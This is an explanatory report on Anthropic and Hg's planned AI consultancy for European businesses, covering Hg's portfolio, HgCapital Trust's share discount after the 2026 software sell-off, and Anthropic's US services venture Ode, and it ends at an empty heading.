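# Anthropic and Hg's planned AI consultancy for European businesses

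## The companies involved and how an AI consultancy works

In October 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, and Hg, a London private-equity firm, planned to back a new company that would place AI engineers and consultants inside European businesses. *Anthropic and Hg reportedly plan AI consultancy for European firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarised the report, which relied on unnamed people familiar with the plans. Hg announced the funding on 3 November in *New AI transformation company raises funding to advance AI adoption in Europe* (2026). The backers expect the new European company to open before the end of the year.

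Anthropic charges for the use of its models, roughly by the word, and Hg buys companies and later sells them, so neither backer is a consultancy.

### What Anthropic sells

Anthropic trains large AI models, called Claude, and sells access to them. People use Claude as an assistant or, through Claude Code, as a programming tool. Businesses can also connect Claude to their own software through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Some customers pay a subscription. For heavier business use, Anthropic usually charges by the amount of text Claude processes and generates, measured in tokens, which are fragments of text that average about three-quarters of an English word.

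Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an interview with Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, gives Claude Opus 5's list price as $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much. Suppose an insurer has Opus 5 read 100,000 claim files of 5,000 tokens each and write a 500-token summary of each one. Reading 500 million tokens would cost $2,500 and writing 50 million would cost $1,250, for a total of $3,750, or less than four cents a file.

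At those prices, a single experiment brings Anthropic very little. It earns substantial revenue when thousands of companies run such jobs every day, and above all when they run agents, programs that work through a task in many steps and call the model at each one. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, and 11,900 business customers that each bring in more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 at the end of September 2025. Some of that revenue comes through cloud providers, which resell Claude and keep a share of the sale. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic counts the customer's full payment as revenue in such sales, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share, so the two companies' headline figures are not directly comparable.

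Businesses account for roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Rolfes, who told Morningstar that this income looks "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". Customers who pay by use can cut back the next month, and some have balked at their bills; Rolfes gives Uber as an example. Anthropic therefore has good reason to want businesses to use Claude in their daily operations, where switching it off would disrupt work, and not only in pilots, the small trials that companies run before committing. It also has investors to persuade. On 26 October, three days after Stanciuc's article appeared, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that an American company submits to the regulator before it first sells shares to the public.

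### Hg and the private-equity fund

Hg said in March 2026 that it manages about $110 billion and owns around 60 companies, which together employ more than 140,000 people. Most of them sell business software and related services, such as payroll systems, tax and accounting programs, and tools for lawyers, insurers and healthcare providers. Hg looks for companies that earn much of their revenue from subscriptions, do not depend on any one large buyer and keep at least 90% of their customers. Accounting software, for example, tends to keep its customers because a practice with ten years of clients' records in one program seldom moves to another.

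Hg buys these companies mostly with money from more than 200 outside investors, including pension funds, endowments, insurers and sovereign wealth funds. The investors commit sums to a fund that Hg manages, and Hg collects the cash as it finds companies to buy. A business that the fund owns, wholly or in part, is called a portfolio company. Hg typically keeps one for about five years or longer, tries to make it bigger and more profitable, and sells it to another fund, to a company in the same industry or on the stock market. Hg takes its fees and a share of the profit, then returns the rest of the proceeds to the investors. It runs three lines of funds, which differ mainly in the size of the purchase. Mercury is for deals that need more than €100 million of investors' money, Genesis for those above €500 million, and Saturn for those above $1 billion.

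Buyers and sellers in this market usually express price as a multiple of EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation), which approximates the profit a business makes from its operations. The multiple at which a fund sells a company can change its investors' returns even if the company performs equally well. Suppose a fund buys a payroll-software company with EBITDA of €10 million for 15 times that, or €150 million, using a €60 million loan and €90 million from its investors. Six years later, EBITDA has reached €20 million and the next buyer also pays 15 times, or €300 million. After the fund repays the loan, €240 million remains, about 2.7 times what the investors put in, ignoring interest and fees. If software has gone out of fashion and the buyer pays only 10 times, the price is €200 million and the investors get back about 1.6 times their money on the same basis.

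Private-equity firms are interested in AI engineers because of the same arithmetic. If a portfolio company sells for 15 times EBITDA, a tool that saves it €1 million a year adds €15 million to the sale price, provided the buyer believes the saving will last. Hg already employs about 150 AI specialists to help its companies find such gains.

A real sale from the same month as the *Financial Times* report is harder to analyse than the example. HgCapital Trust's *Hg announces the full exit of Gen II* gives the history of Gen II, an American firm that does bookkeeping and administration for investment funds. Hg and the investor General Atlantic led an investment in it in 2020. Revenue and EBITDA quadrupled, and on 6 October 2026 the private-equity firm KKR agreed to buy Gen II at an enterprise value of $5.1 billion, which covers its debt as well as its shares. The parties did not publish Gen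 II's EBITDA, so outsiders cannot work out the multiple. Hg says that its staff brought AI and automation to the onboarding of clients and the checking of bank records, but it does not say how much this added to profit. Gen II also bought four other companies during this period, so anyone crediting AI with the result would first have to separate its effect from that of the acquisitions.

### How ordinary shareholders take part

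Private-equity funds are mostly closed to ordinary savers, and they tie money up for years. Savers can instead invest in Hg's deals through HgCapital Trust (HgT), an investment company on the London Stock Exchange that is the largest single investor in those deals. Anyone with a brokerage account can buy HgT shares and sell them on any trading day.

HgT invests its own money alongside Hg's institutional clients. When Hg bought into Nourish, a British maker of software for care providers, in August 2026, HgCapital Trust's *Hg announces an investment in Nourish* put HgT's share at about £20 million, with the other clients investing through the Mercury fund. In October 2026, HgT's net asset value, the estimated value of what it owns minus what it owes, was about £2.4 billion, or 529.5 pence a share, with Gen II counted at the agreed sale price. HgT had also promised about £2.0 billion to future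 Hg deals and had an estimated £347 million available to invest. That £347 million included what HgT could still borrow from its bank and the proceeds of deals already announced, and the Gen II sale should close only in 2027. HgT will meet its promises over several years, and it needs sales like Gen II's to do so.

The shares can trade above or below net asset value. In June 2026 Hg argued that the market price materially undervalued the portfolio, and HgCapital Trust's *Hg to increase strategic investment in HgT* announced that the firm, its partners and its employees planned to raise their combined holding from about 6% to more than 15%. Managers have an incentive to call their own portfolios undervalued, but Hg was also proposing to invest more money in the shares.

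HgT is also investing in the European company, alongside clients of the Saturn fund and some individual "angel" investors, according to HgCapital Trust's *Hg invests in new AI venture alongside Anthropic*, which does not disclose the terms. A start-up is an odd investment for Saturn, which usually makes much larger purchases. The stake may make little difference to HgT shareholders in the early years. The sale of Gen II, a $5.1 billion business, raised net asset value by 4.0 pence a share, less than 1%. Unless HgT has taken an unusually large stake, the consultancy would have to grow a great deal to have the same effect.

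### What a forward-deployed engineer does

The European company will rely on forward-deployed engineers. These engineers work for the supplier but build and maintain software inside the client's business, often sitting beside the people who will use it.

Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman* (2026) describes a typical engagement for Ode, the American services company that Anthropic set up with those and other investors. In its example, clinicians at a group of doctors' practices lose hours each day to documentation, billing codes, compliance reviews and prior authorisations, which are requests for an insurer to approve a treatment in advance. A small team of engineers first meets with the clinicians and IT staff to learn how the work is done and where Claude could help most.

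Suppose they choose prior authorisations. At present a nurse opens the patient's record, looks up the insurer's rules, copies the relevant findings into a form and waits. The engineers write a program that fetches the record and the rules, sends both to Claude and gets back a draft of the form, with the supporting lines from the record marked. The nurse checks the draft and sends it. Much of the work has little to do with AI, such as connecting the program to an old records system, making sure it opens only the files it should, and keeping a log of what it did.

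Before nurses rely on the program, the engineers run it on several hundred past requests whose outcomes they know, and review the failures. Claude might overlook test results that arrive as scanned pages, or apply a rule that the insurer dropped last year. The engineers correct these faults and try the program in one practice for a few weeks, then extend it to the others.

The program also needs continuing upkeep. Insurers revise their forms, the records system gets updated, and every few months Anthropic releases a new model, which may be better overall but still respond differently to the same instructions. The engineers have to rerun the old cases before they switch models. Goldman Sachs, one of Ode's investors, makes this upkeep part of the case for the business, because a client's system has to change as better models arrive and Ode's engineers work closely with Anthropic's research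 and product teams. Goldman also says the necessary expertise is scarce even among sophisticated organisations. A large bank can still hire such people, but a regional hospital group or a mid-sized manufacturer usually cannot. Marc Nachmann, who heads asset and wealth management at Goldman, told CFOtech UK that the new firm would give companies of that size access to forward-deployed engineers.

A business could instead buy ready-made software. The software would usually cost less and be available within days, but the business would get the same product as every other customer and have to adapt its habits to fit. Buying off the shelf makes sense for payroll, where most companies need nearly the same thing. It works less well when the problem is how one group of clinics handles its paperwork.

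Strategy advice is a separate service. Advisers interview the client's managers, study its costs and recommend where AI might pay off, but the client then has to find someone to build it. *Why consulting giants aren't quaking at Anthropic's new AI venture* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) describes the major consulting firms as having concentrated on advice about adopting AI, but several, including Accenture and Deloitte, also work as systems integrators, which install technology and connect it to the client's existing systems. Anthropic credits such firms with leading this work for the world's largest companies. Forward-deployed engineering is closer to their integration work than to their advice.

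### Why services earn less than software

A software company writes its product once, so each additional customer adds only some computing and support costs. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, can therefore be high. Morningstar puts the gross margins of Microsoft and the business-software firm ServiceNow at around 70%.

A services company sells its employees' time. A hypothetical firm with 50 engineers, each of whom brings in €200,000 a year and costs €130,000, has revenue of €10 million, direct costs of €6.5 million and a gross margin of 35%. To double its revenue, the firm must hire another 50 engineers, and its margin stays at 35%. If the original 50 spend a fifth of their paid time between projects, revenue drops to €8 million while salaries stay the same, and the margin falls to about 19%. Any firm that bills for people depends on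 headcount in this way, which is why investors generally pay a lower multiple for service profits than for software profits.

Anthropic's own business falls somewhere between the two. It does not need a new engineer for each customer, but every answer from Claude uses expensive computing. Before the share-sale filing, Rolfes estimated a gross margin of about 44% and thought the company would need about 70% to support its long-term spending commitments. The filing later showed rapid improvement in a related measure, computing costs as a share of revenue. According to Tully, these costs exceeded revenue in the last quarter of 2025, but in the second quarter of 2026 they were $5.6 billion against revenue of $11.6 billion.

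AI may make service revenue depend less on headcount. Engineers who use Claude to write code can finish more projects in a year, and they can reuse parts of one client's system for the next. Hg reports productivity gains of "up to 2.7x" from AI agents in software engineering at its leading portfolio companies, but this is the highest gain among top performers and doesn't indicate the average. The effect of such gains on the consultancy's profits would depend on how it charges. A firm that bills by the day earns less when a job takes half as long, while one that charges a fixed price keeps the savings until competitors lower their prices.

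The backers can also profit from a project in ways that don't appear in the consultancy's accounts. For example, a hypothetical project at one of Hg's companies might bring the consultancy a €500,000 fee and a one-time profit of €150,000, shared among all its owners. If the client then spends €200,000 a year on Claude to run the finished system, Anthropic keeps about €88,000 of that at Rolfes's estimated margin. If the system also saves the client €300,000 a year after paying for Claude, the company's sale price at 15 times EBITDA rises by €4.5 million, most of which goes to Hg's investors. If the client abandons the system after the pilot, the project brings in only the fee.

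## Hg and Anthropic from 2023 to September 2026

Hg and Anthropic had worked together for about three years before the *Financial Times* reported their plan for a consultancy. Early in 2026, new Anthropic products helped set off a fall in software shares, and by May HgT's share price was down by more than a third. Investors feared that AI would damage the kind of business Hg owns. Hg responded by pushing its businesses to use more AI.

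### When the partnership began

On 21 September 2026 Hg marked three years of working with Anthropic, which puts the start in autumn 2023. HgCapital Trust (HgT) dates Hg's partnerships with AI companies, including Anthropic, "from 2023 onwards". According to Stanciuc, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had worked with Hg's portfolio companies since 2024. Papst (2026), in *HgT — Key takeaways from the 2026 CMD*, also gives 2024 as the start. HgT paid the research firm Edison for that note, which followed an investor event in June.

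Most likely, Hg itself began working with Anthropic in 2023 and its portfolio companies followed in 2024. This fits the newspaper's date, which is only for the portfolio companies. Some doubt remains because Papst's date is for the collaboration as a whole.

By June 2026 any Hg company could use Anthropic's products through the arrangement, and Hg had tested some of them before general release. Hg had similar partnerships with Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, with Forethought and Fin, which sell customer-service agents, and with several others.

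Hg's companies build AI products that can switch between models, so they don't depend on Claude. They match the model to the difficulty of the task, a practice called model routing. Papst reports that open-source and small models handle 80% of the tokens. That leaves at most a fifth for Anthropic, OpenAI and the other leading laboratories, although their tokens usually cost more. Cognition's chief executive says companies can make routine coding five to ten times more cost-efficient by avoiding the leading laboratories' models. Anthropic had access to around 60 software companies through Hg, but it had to compete for most of their spending.

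### Hg Catalyst

Much of this work goes through Hg Catalyst, an incubator that Hg launched in November 2025 with more than 80 engineers, product managers and designers in London and New York. Small teams join a portfolio company and build AI products for it to sell. The method resembles forward-deployed engineering, except that Hg's funds own the client.

GTreasury, whose software helps companies manage their cash, is Hg's favourite example. Catalyst helped it develop a product called GSmart AI, and in October 2025 the blockchain payments company Ripple agreed to buy GTreasury for 97% more than its value in HgT's books. Hg calls the sale its first "AI-driven exit" and says the product sped up GTreasury's growth and attracted Ripple. Papst understands that Ripple looked closely at GTreasury's plans for AI products. Nobody outside the deal can tell how much of the price was for AI and how much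 was for GTreasury's existing customers.

By June 2026, about 100 of Hg's roughly 150 AI specialists were builders at Catalyst. According to Papst, 20 of the builders were in-house and more than 80 were contractors, so contractors made up about half of all the specialists. Hg was spending more than $80 million a year of its own money on this work. Hg has since extended the Catalyst name to its whole team for improving portfolio companies and renamed the incubator Hg Catalyst Labs, as its *Same direction, faster* shows. The European company is to work alongside Hg's specialists rather than replace them.

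### What the $260 million measures

In June 2026 HgCapital Trust announced that Hg's companies had more than 1,600 AI projects, representing about $260 million of "budgeted EBITDA impact". This figure is a plan and may differ from the projects' actual effect on earnings. For example, a company can budget for an AI support agent to save it €500,000 next year before the agent has answered any customers. If the agent works badly and saves nothing, the budgeted figure stays the same until somebody revises it.

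A footnote to the announcement dates the figure to 31 December 2025 and describes it as an aggregate benefit across the Hg portfolio. Papst adds that the figure comes from a survey of the companies, and that total profits may not rise by the same amount, because companies may spend part of the gain on growth or lose it to other costs.

The amount is also small for a portfolio of this size. Hg's companies are worth about $190 billion including debt. Papst puts equity at about 70% of their value and net debt at 7.2 times EBITDA, which implies roughly $57 billion of debt and $8 billion of EBITDA. By that rough estimate, the AI projects would add about 3% to annual profit if they all met their budgets. HgT's holdings increased their EBITDA by 19% in 2025, so AI savings could explain only a modest part of that growth.

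When Catalyst launched in November 2025, Hg said AI initiatives were "delivering" more than $130 million of EBITDA uplift. The figure for the end of December is twice as large, but Hg described it as budgeted rather than delivered, so the two numbers probably measure different things. The number of projects rose about fivefold, from more than 300 in 2024.

Sales of AI products are a better test, because customers have to agree to pay. In November 2025, more than ten Hg companies were getting over 10% of their new bookings (newly signed business) from AI. In June 2026, around twelve were, or about a fifth of the portfolio, so the number had changed little in seven months. Hg wants every company to pass 10% during 2026. It has also asked each company to triple engineering productivity, automate 40% of support work and raise its EBITDA margin by two percentage points.

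### The sell-off of early 2026

HgT's shareholders were heavily exposed to any loss of confidence in business software. Citywire's *HgCapital slides 9% as new Anthropic tool shakes up software* reported that 31% of the portfolio was in accounting, 22% in payroll and 19% in legal compliance, a total of 72%.

HgT's shares began to fall sharply in late January, and Anthropic then deepened the fall by unveiling a tool for legal work. In early February the shares dropped another 9% in a single morning, to 368p, their lowest price since October 2023. That brought the loss to 26.5% in about a week, most of it before that morning. Relx, which sells legal and scientific information, lost 14.6% in the same week, and the credit-data company Experian lost 7.9%. JP Morgan Cazenove withdrew its favourable rating on HgT, citing the uncertain outlook for software valuations and concern about AI disruption.

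HgT's net asset value had hardly moved, because Hg estimates it only periodically. AJ Bell's *HgCapital Trust notes public market volatility but net asset value up* (2026) gives 561.9p a share for the end of 2025. The share price's discount to net asset value reached 31%, according to QuotedData's *HgCapital manager says business software providers can survive AI if they "mobilise"*. The discount had averaged about 8% over the previous ten years.

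HgT responded with a share buyback programme, and its directors also bought shares. Edison (2026) reported that the discount had narrowed to 19% by 11 February. On 24 February Anthropic released ten more plug-ins, which connect Claude to particular kinds of office work. Reuters' *Anthropic Expands Software Disruption with 10 New Agentic AI Tools* (2026) lists investment banking, wealth management, human resources and private equity among the fields they cover. By 12 March the discount was back at 27%.

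### Why investors feared for accounting and payroll software

With its legal tool, Anthropic began selling finished tools to a profession, where software companies might have expected to buy its models and sell the tools themselves. The legal tool can't run a payroll, but if Claude can read and review a contract, a similar tool might read invoices and enter them in a company's accounts.

Software companies could lose revenue even if their customers kept the software, because many charge by the seat, a fee for each person who uses the program. If an accounting practice pays €100 a month for each of 20 bookkeepers, and AI means it needs only ten, the supplier's monthly revenue from that practice falls from €2,000 to €1,000.

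Customers may also do more of their work outside the program, and Hg's *Monetising the agentic layer* acknowledges that this has started. Salesforce, the American sales software company, has opened its whole platform to other companies' agents, and business customers are connecting general-purpose agents to their existing software. An employee might then ask the agent for everything and rarely open the program, which would become a place to store records. Hg warns that slow companies "risk ceding the agentic layer to someone else". Papst adds that some customers may build their own agents or hire systems integrators to build them, and that large customers may prefer a single platform, such as ServiceNow's, to control agents across the business.

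Share prices can fall even if none of this reduces profits today. Suppose a software company earns €10 million a year and investors expect that to continue indefinitely. If they discount future profits at 10% a year, the company is worth €100 million, and about €62 million of that comes from profits more than five years away. If they then see a one-in-three chance that AI will make the product worthless after year five, the company's value drops to about €79 million, even though its current results haven't changed.

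Similarly, the typical listed American subscription-software company had lost about 20% of its valuation multiple, according to calculations in *HgT — SaaS and AI go hand in hand* (Papst, 2026), another note that HgT paid for. Sales forecasts for these companies remained healthy, and Papst attributes the low valuations mainly to worries about the distant future.

### Hg's reply

Matthew Brockman, who chairs Hg's investment committee, responded during the week of the February crash. QuotedData reports that he conceded that AI products were winning customers and that growth in traditional subscription software was slowing. But he argued that established companies "will win if they mobilise" because they have data nobody else holds, know their customers' trades in detail and already have a way to sell to them. They also run processes in which the customer needs the same correct answer every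 time.

That last point matters in payroll, for example, because a language model can misread a rule or give different answers to the same question, and a payroll department can't accept either when it calculates tax for 3,000 people. Conventional software applies the rule the same way every month. A company that owns such software could add a model that reads an email about an employee's new hours, enters the change and sends it to a manager for approval, while the old program still calculates the pay. A newcomer with only the model would have to build the pay calculation software, keep it up to date with tax law and persuade customers to trust it.

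Hg calls the result a "system of action", software that does the work as well as recording it. Hg hopes customers will pay for it partly with money they now spend on wages. Brockman compared the $1 trillion software market with the more than $50 trillion spent on human labour, then added, "Let's not get carried away". Hg's companies would capture only some of that, and only if they rebuilt themselves quickly.

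Hg also responded to the concern about seats in June, when it told investors that about half of its companies' revenue, and 70–85% at the top companies, already depended on outcomes such as the number of invoices processed. The accounting practice in the example above would pay a supplier that charges by the invoice the same amount with ten bookkeepers as with twenty, as long as the number of invoices stayed the same.

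The evidence so far favours Hg. HgT's companies increased revenue by 17% in 2025, or 11% without acquisitions, and Hg's head of research says there is little sign of new AI companies taking customers in processes that demand exact answers. But investors were worried about profits five or ten years away, and one good year is weak evidence about those.

Papst thinks the danger is lower for Hg than for many software investors because Hg's companies sell mainly to small and medium-sized businesses, which rarely build their own AI systems. This protection depends partly on how hard it is to hire people who can build them. Consultancies that send AI engineers into mid-sized companies would weaken that protection, and Hg has now agreed to fund one.

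### HgT's shares after the crash

Shares in listed software companies recovered in the spring, but those of HgCapital Trust (HgT) mostly did not. HgT compared its shares with the IGV index, which tracks listed software companies. The index was down 29% for the year on 10 April, then gained 40% after several of its members reported good results from AI, leaving it down 1% for the year by 2 June. HgT did not reach its low until 21 May, when it was down 36% for the year, and it was still down 21% on 2 June. The choice of 2 June favours the index, which soon fell again and was down 13% for the year when Papst wrote on 11 June.

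HgT's discount stayed wide through the summer. The April figures below come from the *HgCapital Trust* page of the AIC, the trade body for investment companies, and the August figures come from *HgT — HgT's NAV stabilises in Q226* (Papst and Thompson, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Net asset value per share | Discount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March | 410p | 561.5p | 27.0% | Papst |
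| End of April | 370p | 559.9p | 33.9% | AIC |
| 11 June | 387p | 528.3p | 26.7% | Papst |
| 10 August | 396p | 530.7p | 25.4% | Papst and Thompson |

More than half of the narrowing between April and June came from a lower net asset value, so it overstates any recovery. Hg values its unlisted companies partly by comparison with listed ones, and passes on roughly 20–40% of any change in their multiples. A 20% fall on the stock market therefore takes about 4–8% off the multiples Hg uses, while growth in profits usually adds about 3% a quarter. The effect appeared in the first-quarter results, and net asset value then held steady. Sharecast News' *HgCapital Trust NAV stabilises despite software valuation squeeze* (2026) reports that good trading offset a further fall in multiples in the second quarter.

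Hg believes the 25% discount means the shares are too cheap. Sceptical investors can reply that Hg's valuations are too high, since they reflect less than half of the fall in listed companies' value. Debt adds to the risk. Loans finance about 30% of the portfolio's value, so a 10% fall in the companies' value cuts the equity by about 14%. Yields on dollar loans to software companies rose from about 9% to 12% in the first four months of 2026, although more than three-quarters of the debt at Hg's companies falls due in 2029 or later.

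Sales can help to settle the argument, because a buyer's price replaces Hg's estimate. Besides GTreasury, Hg sold Intelerad, a medical-imaging software company, for more than 60% above its earlier valuation. But Hg announced both sales in the autumn of 2025, before the crash. It sold Geomatikk during the sell-off for only slightly more than its valuation.

AIC's *HgCapital proves its business as usual after tech rout* reports that HgT also pointed to two deals Hg completed in February: the purchase of OneStream, which makes software for finance departments, and new investment in Septeo, a company Hg already owned. Both went ahead at valuations in line with the end of 2025. They are weaker evidence than a sale, because Hg was buying OneStream and its lenders had committed to their terms in early January. But outside investors asked for more of both deals than Hg had to offer, so some still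 accepted its prices.

HgT's shares made no lasting gains over the summer. HgCapital Trust's *About HgT* shows a loss of 23.0%, including dividends, for the year to 30 September, against 3.1% for net asset value. That period ended before AI shares fell in the autumn.

### Hg's plan to buy more of HgT

Hg's plan to buy more HgT shares was a bet that its side of this argument was right. HgT has about 453 million shares, so raising the stake from 6% to 15% would have cost roughly £160 million at the June price. Partners and employees had already bought about £20 million of shares in 2026. They also had more than £600 million in Hg's current investments and had committed over £800 million to its newest funds, so the plan would add to an already large exposure.

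Progress over the first three months was slow. HgCapital Trust's *Holding(s) in Company & Update on Hg Shareholding* reports that a "concert party" (shareholders who act together) made up of Hg and certain senior people held 6.0% of the votes on 7 September. In June the senior people had held about 5.3%, and other staff held the rest of Hg's 6%. An increase of 0.7 points in three months would have cost around £12 million. At that pace Hg would need about three more years to reach 15%, which may still count as the "medium term" it had promised.

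### The September 2026 extension

On 21 September Hg (2026) announced that it was extending its collaboration with Anthropic to bring agentic AI capabilities across its portfolio, and HgCapital Trust (2026) told its shareholders the same day. Hg's companies could already get Anthropic's products, but they needed engineers for the harder job of building agents into payroll, accounting and compliance software that customers trust to be right. Catalyst had only 20 in-house builders in June to serve around 60 companies, so Hg had good reason to want more.

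## The American models: Ode and the OpenAI Deployment Company, May to October 2026

When Hg extended its work with Anthropic in September 2026, Anthropic already had a services company in the United States. Anthropic and three investment firms had announced it on 4 May and named it Ode in July. News of OpenAI's version, the OpenAI Deployment Company, also came out on 4 May. Both companies send engineers to work inside client businesses, and both look for their first clients among the companies their investors own. They differ most in who loses money if the venture does badly.

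### The money behind Ode

Anthropic's partners were Blackstone, the world's largest manager of private investments; Hellman & Friedman, a private-equity firm that makes a few large deals; and the asset-management arm of Goldman Sachs. Apollo, General Atlantic, Leonard Green, the venture-capital firm Sequoia and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, also invested. The joint release, which Goldman Sachs published, describes a standalone company with Anthropic engineers on its team.

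The release gave no amounts. Private Banker International, citing the *Financial Times* and its unnamed sources, reports that the backers had committed roughly $1.5 billion, including $300 million each from Anthropic, Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman and $150 million each from Goldman Sachs and General Atlantic. Those five commitments total $1.2 billion, which leaves about $300 million for the other four backers. SiliconANGLE's *New Anthropic-, Blackstone-backed AI services firm acquires Fractional AI* (2026) attributes the whole $1.5 billion to the four founders, but the amounts it lists for them total only $1.05 billion. These sums are commitments, so Ode may not have received all the cash yet.

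The backers disclosed no valuation, so outsiders can't work out how much each one owns. If each backer received shares in proportion to the money it put in, Anthropic would own 20%, and the investment firms together could outvote it. Anthropic may have negotiated a larger stake, since it also supplies engineers and lends the company its name. The $300 million is a small sum for Anthropic, which takes in that much revenue in less than two and a half days at its rate for the second quarter of 2026.

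### Why mid-sized companies

Anthropic's examples of intended clients were community banks, mid-sized manufacturers and regional health systems, which lack their own AI engineers. Ode also joined the partner network of systems integrators that install Claude for the largest companies. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, said that demand for Claude was "significantly outpacing any single delivery model".

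The group of doctors' practices in Anthropic's announcement shows why this market might suit a small team. Its many sites do the same work, so a tool that succeeds at one can spread to the others. Anthropic did not present the group as a real client, though.

Engineers from Anthropic's Applied AI group help Ode's staff decide where to use Claude, build the systems, and support clients afterwards. An independent consultancy can use the same models, but it would not normally have this contact with the people who develop them.

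Ode's investors together own hundreds of companies, which they expected to be among its first clients, alongside independent businesses. This should make selling much easier, because a private-equity owner can introduce Ode to a company's chief executive and ask for a plan. A manufacturer that has never heard of Ode might take months to choose a supplier.

The owners also want to show buyers some progress with AI. *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites an earlier *Fortune* report that 85% of buyers consider AI-enabled finance capabilities when they value a company. That figure covers only finance departments and does not show how much more those buyers would pay.

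An investor that owns part of both Ode and its client has a possible conflict of interest, because it could push the client into an expensive project. Suppose a Blackstone fund owns all of a company, Blackstone also owns 20% of Ode, and Ode overcharges the company by $500,000. The company loses the full $500,000, while Blackstone's share of Ode's extra profit is only $100,000, so an investor with both stakes would lose money overall. The danger is greater if the two stakes are held with different people's money, which can happen because investment firms manage many separate funds. Goldman's Marc Nachmann described Ode as an investment opportunity for Goldman's clients, who may not be the investors in the companies that hire Ode.

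### From Fractional AI to Ode

On 21 May, 17 days after the announcement, Blackstone (2026) reported that the new company had bought Fractional AI, a San Francisco firm that builds AI systems for businesses. The purchase gave the company its first team of engineers. Chris Taylor, Eddie Siegel and Travis May, who had worked together at the data company LiveRamp, founded Fractional AI in 2024. The parties did not disclose the price.

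Fractional AI had already worked for companies that Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman owned, so both investors had seen what it could do. According to MarketScale, it had also spent 11 months in a partnership with OpenAI that ended with the sale. Anthropic and its partners therefore gained a team that might otherwise have kept installing a competitor's models.

On 15 July, Hellman & Friedman (2026) announced the name "Ode with Anthropic", usually shortened to Ode. Taylor became chief executive and Siegel chief technology officer, the jobs they had held at Fractional AI. Rodney Zemmel, who leads the Blackstone team that works with its portfolio companies, sits on Ode's board.

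Ode had about 100 engineers at the time. More than half were former founders, according to the executives, and most had at least ten years' experience and an advanced degree. A Blackstone executive compared them to "special forces" rather than a large army. Engineers who have run a company may be better at deciding which of a client's problems are worth solving, and may need less supervision on site. But they are hard to find and can start their own companies, so Ode can't easily hire thousands of them.

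*Anthropic and Blackstone launch Ode, an AI implementation firm* (Dina, 2026) reports that Taylor told TechCrunch it was "pretty easy to imagine" Ode being worth a trillion dollars one day if it executed well. Suppose each engineer brings in $1 million a year and investors value Ode at a generous ten times its revenue. A trillion-dollar valuation would then take $100 billion of revenue and 100,000 engineers, a thousand times as many as Ode had in July. Ode could reach that valuation with fewer people only if it earned far more from each of them, for example by taking a share of clients' savings.

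Ode describes its approach as "Claude-first", meaning its engineers use Anthropic's models where they can and competitors' models where Claude does not suit the job. MarketScale's account compares choosing a model to choosing a programming language, one decision among many in building a system. Clients benefit from this freedom, but it means Anthropic can't count on all the usage that follows an Ode project. Hg's companies already send most of their tokens to small and open-source models, and Ode's clients could do the same once they run a system themselves.

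Ode bought a second firm, Casper Studios, on 20 August. Ode did not disclose the price of this purchase either (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic's Ode buys the consultancy Casper Studios*). Hornstein, in *Anthropic’s Enterprise AI Venture Buys Consultancy*, counts the deal as Ode's first since it launched under its new name.

Casper's work differs from Fractional AI's. Millward (2026) writes in *Anthropic-Affiliated AI Services Company Ode Acquires Casper Studios* that the purchase adds expertise in skills and connectors for Anthropic's products. A skill is a saved set of instructions for a recurring task, and a connector gives Claude access to another program, such as the one that holds a client's sales records. A company might hire Fractional AI's engineers to build one difficult system for processing claims, then use Casper's methods to help 500 office staff do ordinary work with Claude. Zemmel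 argued for the deal in a statement on Simplify's *Ode with Anthropic* page, saying that very few firms can do both.

### What clients pay and what they get

By November, Ode was still working out how to charge. The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results* describes private-equity firms and AI laboratories trying to settle their prices and hire enough engineers. Le Fil IA's *Ode, la société d'Anthropic soutenue par des fonds de capital-investissement* (2026) gives more detail, but AI agents write the stories on this French news site, so its figures deserve some caution.

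Ode had several dozen clients, according to Le Fil IA. Most paid a fixed fee for a custom tool, which they owned and could keep using or sell without paying royalties. Fewer than 10% paid a bonus linked to performance, a share Ode wants to increase.

The two kinds of fee divide the risk differently. Suppose Ode expects a project to take $1.3 million of its engineers' time and quotes a fixed price of $2 million. If the work takes 50% longer, Ode's costs rise to $1.95 million and its profit nearly disappears. The client pays $2 million either way, even if the finished system saves nothing. Under a performance deal, Ode might charge $1.3 million plus a quarter of the first year's savings. It would earn $2.3 million if the system saved $4 million, but would only cover its costs if the system saved nothing.

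The client and Ode also have to agree on how much the system saved. If a support department answers questions faster after the project, the new agent may be the reason, but the company may also have hired more people or simplified its product. The two sides need to measure performance before the work starts and agree on how to treat later changes. A fixed fee requires no such agreement, which may help explain why most clients still pay one.

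The only client result with numbers comes from LogicGate, which sells software for managing risk and compliance. LogicGate paid a fixed fee of a few million dollars for an agent that helps set up new customers. Setup used to take 120 days and now takes 90 or fewer. LogicGate owns the agent outright, is selling it to other businesses, and plans to launch it publicly at the end of November.

This is encouraging, but it's one case, and the result is given in days, not money. Le Fil IA does not say how many customers LogicGate has set up this way or how much staff time the agent saves. LogicGate is also a software company, with its own programmers and a way to sell the finished agent. A regional hospital group would have less of both advantages and would have to earn back the whole fee from its own savings.

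A few million dollars is a lot for many mid-sized businesses. A company with EBITDA of $10 million would spend almost a third of it on a $3 million project. Its private-equity owner might still approve the project, because at a sale price of 15 times EBITDA, adding $200,000 to annual profit would raise the price by $3 million. A family business with no plans to sell would need 15 years to recover the fee from the same increase in profit. Lichtenberg expected Ode to cost private-equity owners a fraction of what the big consulting firms charge, but wrote that in May, before any prices were known.

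The ownership terms are generous to clients and may limit how much Ode can reuse across projects. Ode's engineers can take what they learned at LogicGate to another job, but LogicGate holds the rights to the agent and may even compete with Ode for the sale.

### Gray's remark about demand

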